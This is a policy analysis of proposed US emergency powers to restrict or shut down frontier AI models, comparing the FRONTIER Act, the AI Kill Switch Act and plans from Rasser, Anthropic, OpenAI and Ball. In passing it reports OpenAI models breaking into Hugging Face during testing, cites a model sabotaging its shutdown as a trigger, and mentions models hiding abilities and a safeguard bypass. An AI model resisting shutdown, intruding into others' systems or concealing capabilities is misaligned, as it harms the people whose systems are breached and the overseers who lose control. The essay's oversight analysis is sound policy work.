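*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed a permanent review agency built on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The agency would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order.

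Rasser published the plan on 23 July 2026, the day that members of Congress introduced two bills on the same subject. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors of the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table compares Rasser's plan with the texts of both bills.

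| | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible, acute threat | An "imminent catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An incident that has already occurred, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or causing ten deaths |
| Who decides | The new agency | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency |
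| Standard of proof | A finding that outsiders have validated, with the burden on the government | A "preliminary determination" at first, then a written finding | The secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred |
| Time limit | A written determination within 30 days, or the order lapses | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | None |
| Appeal | Review by a court | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court once the order is final | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, and the appeals court in Washington within 60 days |
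| Publication | Unclassified findings | Final orders, with redactions; Congress alone receives the first order | A report to Congress; the developer notifies users where practicable |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too imminent for that. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it.

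If the department had not ruled by day 45, the order would end, and the secretary could not then issue a final order or a second provisional order on the same facts. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a developer's petition counts as refused if the secretary does not answer it within five days. An official who wanted to keep a weak order in force could therefore ignore the petition, but under the first bill would have to defend the order.

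The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary restrict particular users, uses or channels instead of a whole model. This would help in a case like Fable 5's, where officials could have limited work on software flaws and left the rest of the service running. Section 8 would be the only lawful means for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court found that kind of express reference to the President missing in *Franklin v. Massachusetts*. A developer could sue over any other action with the same purpose or effect, possibly including a telephone call. But officials could avoid the section by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to the model.

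The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the emergency power would cover fewer dangerous models every year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as mainly a way to find out what developers are doing, with "a big stick attached". Penalties include fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

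*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes Lieu as wanting "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. The Kill Switch Act would make large companies keep the technical ability to do so, which is useful whoever gives the order. However, its emergency power is oddly narrow because the text requires an incident to have happened already. An official with strong evidence of a coming disaster would have to wait for it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* described a broader power, reporting that the secretary could shut down any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

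The bill might not cover the attack that its sponsors cited. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The bill excludes incidents in "structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the technology in question to third parties. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the bill therefore does not cover an unreleased model in a test. The government would reply that the incident stopped being a test when the models broke into somebody else's computers. That seems right, but a company and a cabinet secretary should not have to settle the question during an attack.

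Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and private overseers

Anthropic asked Congress on 10 June to let the government block model releases, two days before the Commerce Department's letter took the company's newest models offline. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework would require independent tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Officials could block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic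 risk.

Anthropic's position has since changed. In October Politico obtained the company's draft bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* noted that the bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

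The chief executive's own proposal a month later was broader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered "an early outline" of legislation with five principles. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about the essay, the government could stop a training run as well as a release if a model's abilities passed a threshold and its safeguards had not kept up, even if no disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. In an earlier article, Parekh noted that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

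A fixed waiting period before a developer puts a model to use could make emergency orders less necessary. Evaluators would have time to examine the model, and no official would have to decide that there was an emergency. But the wait would also delay harmless models, and each week of it would be a burden on a company racing its rivals.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a system in which the government could not stop a release. CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. It would recommend safety measures but "not ... approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)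 called Anthropic's approach "a sharply different answer" and warned that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on does not exist yet.

An evaluator without the power to block a model cannot misuse that power, and the public would have learned more about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 from published findings than it did from officials. The plan fails if CAISI finds something alarming and the developer disagrees, because officials would again have to look for an old statute that might let them act, as they did in June.

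*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, proposed that a government body license private overseers to write safety standards and check that developers met them. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. An overseer could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the standards, and the government could withdraw the licence of an overseer that tolerated violations.

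| | Amodei | OpenAI | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Abilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards | The planned release of a highly capable model | A developer breaks the standards it agreed to |
| Who decides | A qualified government agency | The developer, after CAISI's advice | A licensed private overseer |
| Standard of proof | Tests by the agency or by testers it licenses | None, because nobody can block the release | The overseer's own standards |
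| Time limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | A deadline for the evaluation, which Congress would set | Regular audits, with no emergency deadline |
| Appeal | A defined administrative process, still in outline | No order to appeal against | No shutdown order to appeal against |
| Publication | Disclosure of serious incidents | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The overseer's standards |

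Under Ball's plan, losing protection from lawsuits might persuade a company to repair a model over several months, but it would not take a dangerous one offline quickly. The FRONTIER Act adapts the idea by making the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A public official, rather than the private verifier, would then be accountable for any order to stop the model.

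Other legislators are working on similar powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine such a power with a legal duty of care for developers, and to override state AI laws. *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator have proposed "speed limits" on AI development. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and Mowshowitz quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). OpenAI and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would instead replace state laws on the same risks with a single national law.

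### How the aviation regulator grounds an aircraft

Amodei argued in June that the government should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The FAA already has the kind of emergency power that the bills would create. Under section 46105 of title 49 of the US Code, its administrator can issue an order immediately, "with or without notice", after concluding that an air-safety emergency requires it. The agency must then begin a proceeding at once, but the statute sets no end date for the order. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order can ask a federal appeals court to review it, normally within 60 days.

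The FAA had this power over the Boeing 737 MAX but was slow to use it. On 29 October 2018, a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA told pilots how to respond if faulty sensor data made the aircraft push its nose down, but it let the MAX keep flying. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA waited until 13 March, when wreckage and satellite data suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.

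The FAA administrator had the legal power to ground the MAX from the first crash onwards, and no court or procedure prevented its use. But the FAA was reluctant to act without proof. It had also delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's employees, which congressional investigators later harshly criticised. Officials may therefore not use a power to act quickly, particularly if they depend on the company for information. Foreign regulators were a more effective check because they could ground the aircraft without the FAA's agreement.

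In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it proposed to require for the Boeing 737 MAX and took public comments for 45 days. It ended the plane's grounding that November, after 616 days.

A smaller case went better. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with a similar panel, and 18 days later it approved an inspection that would let them fly again. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also lasted 18 days. But the airlines knew from a public order which part was at fault and which aircraft had it, and they could read what they had to do before flying them again.

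Such openness is harder with AI, because describing a way around a model's safeguards helps people exploit it, while describing a loose panel does not help anybody attack an aircraft. The FAA also had wreckage to examine, but officials worried about a model may have to act on a prediction. And an order to a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The FAA's most ordinary practices apply best to AI: keeping a permanent staff who know the product before anything goes wrong, naming the fault in general terms in the order, and stating a condition for lifting the order.

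### The June report on a 72-hour clock

Rasser designed the emergency review with the June shutdown in mind, so the shutdown is a fair test of it. In Rasser's account, the Commerce Department's letter came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. The scramble began when Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If the review had started exactly 24 hours before the letter, it would have run from Thursday evening to Sunday evening.

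| Time | What happened | What the agency would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, 5:21 p.m. | The scramble was beginning | Recorded the report, asked Amazon for the prompts and the model's answers, and told Anthropic |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The letter arrived, and Anthropic disabled both models within hours | Tried to reproduce the bypass and compared it with results from the pre-release review |
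| Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Both models had been offline for about two days | Decided whether the claim held up and, if necessary, issued a temporary order |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifted the controls | Continued independent checks, or lifted the order early |
| Tuesday 14 July | Fable 5 had been back for almost two weeks | Issued its written determination or let the order lapse |

The last date assumes that the 30 days would run from the temporary order, which Rasser does not specify.

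The biggest difference would have come on Sunday, when the agency would have had options besides leaving the models alone or shutting them down. Rasser proposes remedies that become stricter as the risk grows. For a narrow bypass of the safeguards, the agency would require a repair and monitoring. For a moderate risk of misuse, it could require narrower access and closer record-keeping. If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, it would restrict the model temporarily. It would reserve an emergency order and a classified review for an acute threat to national security.

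If Anthropic was right about the bypass, Fable 5 would have stayed online while the company trained a better filter. If the administration was right, the agency might still have withdrawn Fable 5 from the general public. But it would have had much less reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, because the bypass was little evidence of whether those partners were trustworthy.

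Waiting would also have had a cost, since Fable 5 would have stayed online for 48 hours longer than it did. Let *p* be the probability that the bypass was serious, *H* the harm attackers would have done in those 48 hours if it was, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary 18-day shutdown if it was not. Waiting is better if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If there was a 10% chance that the bypass was serious, officials should have waited unless the possible harm was more than nine times the cost of the shutdown. At 50%, officials should have waited only if the possible harm was smaller than that cost. This assumes that three days of tests would have settled the question and that a mistaken shutdown would have lasted as long as the real one.

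Even a small chance that a flaw could kill people by Saturday morning would justify acting at once. Rasser puts the temporary order after the 72-hour review, so the plan needs an exception for such cases. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would provide one. The agency could restrict the model on Thursday night and use the three days to determine whether the restriction was justified.

Several things would have stayed the same. A company with its own interests would still have raised the alarm, and the agency could not have published the technique before Anthropic had blocked it. Testers could have confirmed that a Chinese model found the same flaws, but whether that made Fable 5 acceptable is a choice for Congress. No repair to the model would have satisfied officials who mainly wanted time to strengthen the government's defences.

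The same report would have given officials no power under the Kill Switch Act, because no covered incident had occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have had to argue that the bypass threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars' worth of property. Anthropic would have replied that other public models gave the same help. The bill weakens that reply because its exclusion for publicly available information covers only sources "other than a foundation model". But the bill also requires that the model's assistance be "not publicly available", and a court might count a rival chatbot's help as public.

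If the secretary had still issued a provisional order on 12 June, it could have lasted until 27 July, four weeks longer than the actual controls. The department would not have had to publish it. The order would have given officials a clear legal basis and Anthropic a hearing, but Anthropic's customers could have been without Fable 5 for longer and known no more about the reason.

### Capture by the largest companies

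Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had opposed licensing since the spring, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot, they supply much of the regulator's expertise, and the regulator's staff may hope to work for them later.

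Critics with a quite different outlook share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a rule that slowed every company would suit it.

Rasser replies that the informal system is already captured, because in June officials acted behind closed doors on a competitor's private report. Rasser concludes that a statutory agency's risk of capture is "strictly less" than that of a system where results depend on who has a secretary's phone number. Rasser is probably right about the June case, but the general claim is too strong, because an agency that has come to favour the largest developers can keep out their rivals for decades, while an improvised deal can end with the administration that made it.

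The safeguards therefore matter more than the comparison. Rasser wants staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a delay before they can take jobs in the industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. The agency would expire unless Congress renewed it, much as emergency powers would under Ackerman's proposal. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest routine duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which addresses much of the concern about start-ups. In a case like June's, it would also help if anyone reporting a rival's model had to declare a commercial interest and the agency had to reproduce the result before relying on it.

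### Political abuse

Libertarians, represented in this debate by the Cato Institute, object to the power itself because officials could use a switch meant for emergencies against companies they dislike. The Next Web raised the same concern about the Kill Switch Act, writing that "it is the Trump administration that would decide when to flip it."

The fear is reasonable because Judge Lin had found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Techdirt's *Administrative procedure act stories* recounts that the August ruling cancelled the Pentagon's action and permanently barred its enforcement, but the ruling came six months after the sanctions began.

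Officials did all of this without a dedicated statute, using procurement and export laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A purpose-built power would at least require them to name a catastrophic risk, write down the facts and defend them at a hearing. It would also make a shutdown easier to order and harder to challenge for lack of legal authority. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how soon a judge can intervene.

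The FRONTIER Act has a serious flaw here, because no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, so a company might wait 45 days. Lin's injunction against the Pentagon took 27 days. The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a critic. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear such a claim anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by letting the district court consider evidence of retaliation from the first day, and by requiring the department to publish a short notice of every provisional order.

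Fixed terms for an agency's leaders would offer less protection than they appear to, because a term does not by itself stop a President from dismissing someone early. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the single director of a consumer finance agency from dismissal. Deadlines and published findings are more dependable because they bind whoever holds the office.

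### Too few qualified staff

Rasser reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. If an emergency review needed four testers on each of three daily shifts, one report would occupy twelve people over a weekend, or about two-fifths of the present staff. Two reports in the same week would occupy about four-fifths.

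Rasser answers that an emergency review checks one specific claim against results the agency already has, which takes much less work than a full evaluation. This is persuasive for a bypass that testers can try to reproduce, but less so for questions like whether a model is hiding its abilities. METR spent about 27 staff-weeks at Anthropic and still gave a wide range for how fast the company was improving its models.

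OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first and add duties as it becomes able to perform them. This is sensible for routine evaluations, but an emergency could happen before CAISI has hired the staff it needs. The FRONTIER Act would give the department 180 days to write rules for private verifiers, who would have to come from the same small group of experts that CAISI and the companies are trying to hire. In the meantime, a secretary could issue an order without any technical assessment. The bill requires an assessment only for a final order, and only if the department has published methods for conducting one, which gives officials a reason not to publish those methods.

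### Power in the security agencies

Emergency powers tend to go to the agencies that hold secret information. The NSA already decides which models count as covered under the President's June order, and the Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary consult the director of national intelligence. Rasser proposes staffing the review agency partly with people on loan from the NSA. They have skills that no civilian office can match, but they would bring the NSA's conflict between defence and spying into the review.

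The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision with a civilian department, but its rule on evidence may be the more important limit. The secretary would have to show the developer everything the order was based on, and the section makes no exception for classified material. An intelligence agency therefore could not shut down a model based on a report that nobody at the company was allowed to see. The rule might also lead officials to leave out their best evidence, or to use another statute when they could not reveal it. A better version would let lawyers and engineers with security clearances examine the secret evidence for the developer, and have a judge settle disputes about what they could see.
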